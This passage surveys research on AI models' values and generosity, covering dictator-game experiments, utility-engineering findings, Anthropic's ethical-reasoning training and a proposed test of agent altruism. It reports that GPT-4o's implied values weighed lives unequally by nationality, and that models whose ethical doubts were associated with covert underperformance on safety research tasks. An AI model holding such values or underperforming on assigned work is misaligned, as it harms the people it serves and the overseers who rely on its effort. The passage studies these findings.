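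Irrelevant influences can still affect models that reason before answering. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models divided sums of $5 to $15 and gave more when researchers had put them into a sad state. Sadness shifts people's giving in the same direction. Models that didn't reason first responded less consistently.

Moral licensing is harder to study in a model, because a new conversation usually begins with no record of earlier good deeds. In a 2025 experiment on a related effect, Steven Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin. Its opinion of Putin then shifted towards the position it had argued, and shifted further when the researchers had appeared to let it choose which essay to write. If the same consistency held for kindness, a model that had just helped someone would be more likely to help again. But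 writing an essay about a politician is very different from making a sacrifice, and the model may only have been continuing the earlier text.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether a single scale of values could explain the choices. Such a scale explained the choices better in larger models, which were also less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

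Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value a model placed on an amount of something often followed a logarithmic curve. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. This is some evidence against the idea that minds become more sensitive to scope as they become more consistent, at least among models of that period. If an AI divided a budget by adding up logarithmic values like these, its σ would be 1 and every weak motive would get a share equal to its weight. But the models only compared pairs of outcomes and never had to divide a budget, so we can't tell whether they would add up the values this way.

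To protect anyone, a weak motive must also carry over from training to situations the developers never thought of. In May 2026 Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success with this in older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and this cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

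This suggests that a model may learn a value better from reasons and examples than from practising the right answers. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model's values can also affect its work without anyone intending it. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that a model's ethical doubts were associated with worse work on assigned tasks.

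None of these experiments measures what share of its own resources an AI would spend on others. The money in the dictator games is imaginary, so a model that gives away half of its $10 loses nothing it could have used for another goal, whereas a person would lose $5 she could have spent. The model's equal split may therefore reflect what it has learned about polite answers. Most of the models also had reason to expect that a person would read their answers, and they made one decision at a time, with no budget that carried over to the next.

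A better test would give an AI agent a large computing budget and a goal that could always use more computing time. As it worked, the agent would come across people it could help by giving up a little of that time. Researchers could vary the size of the budget and how much time helping took, then measure how each affected the share of the budget the agent spent on helping. They could also see whether it noticed people whom nobody had mentioned. But the developer would still own the budget and could take it back, and an agent that understood this might help people for the developer's sake.
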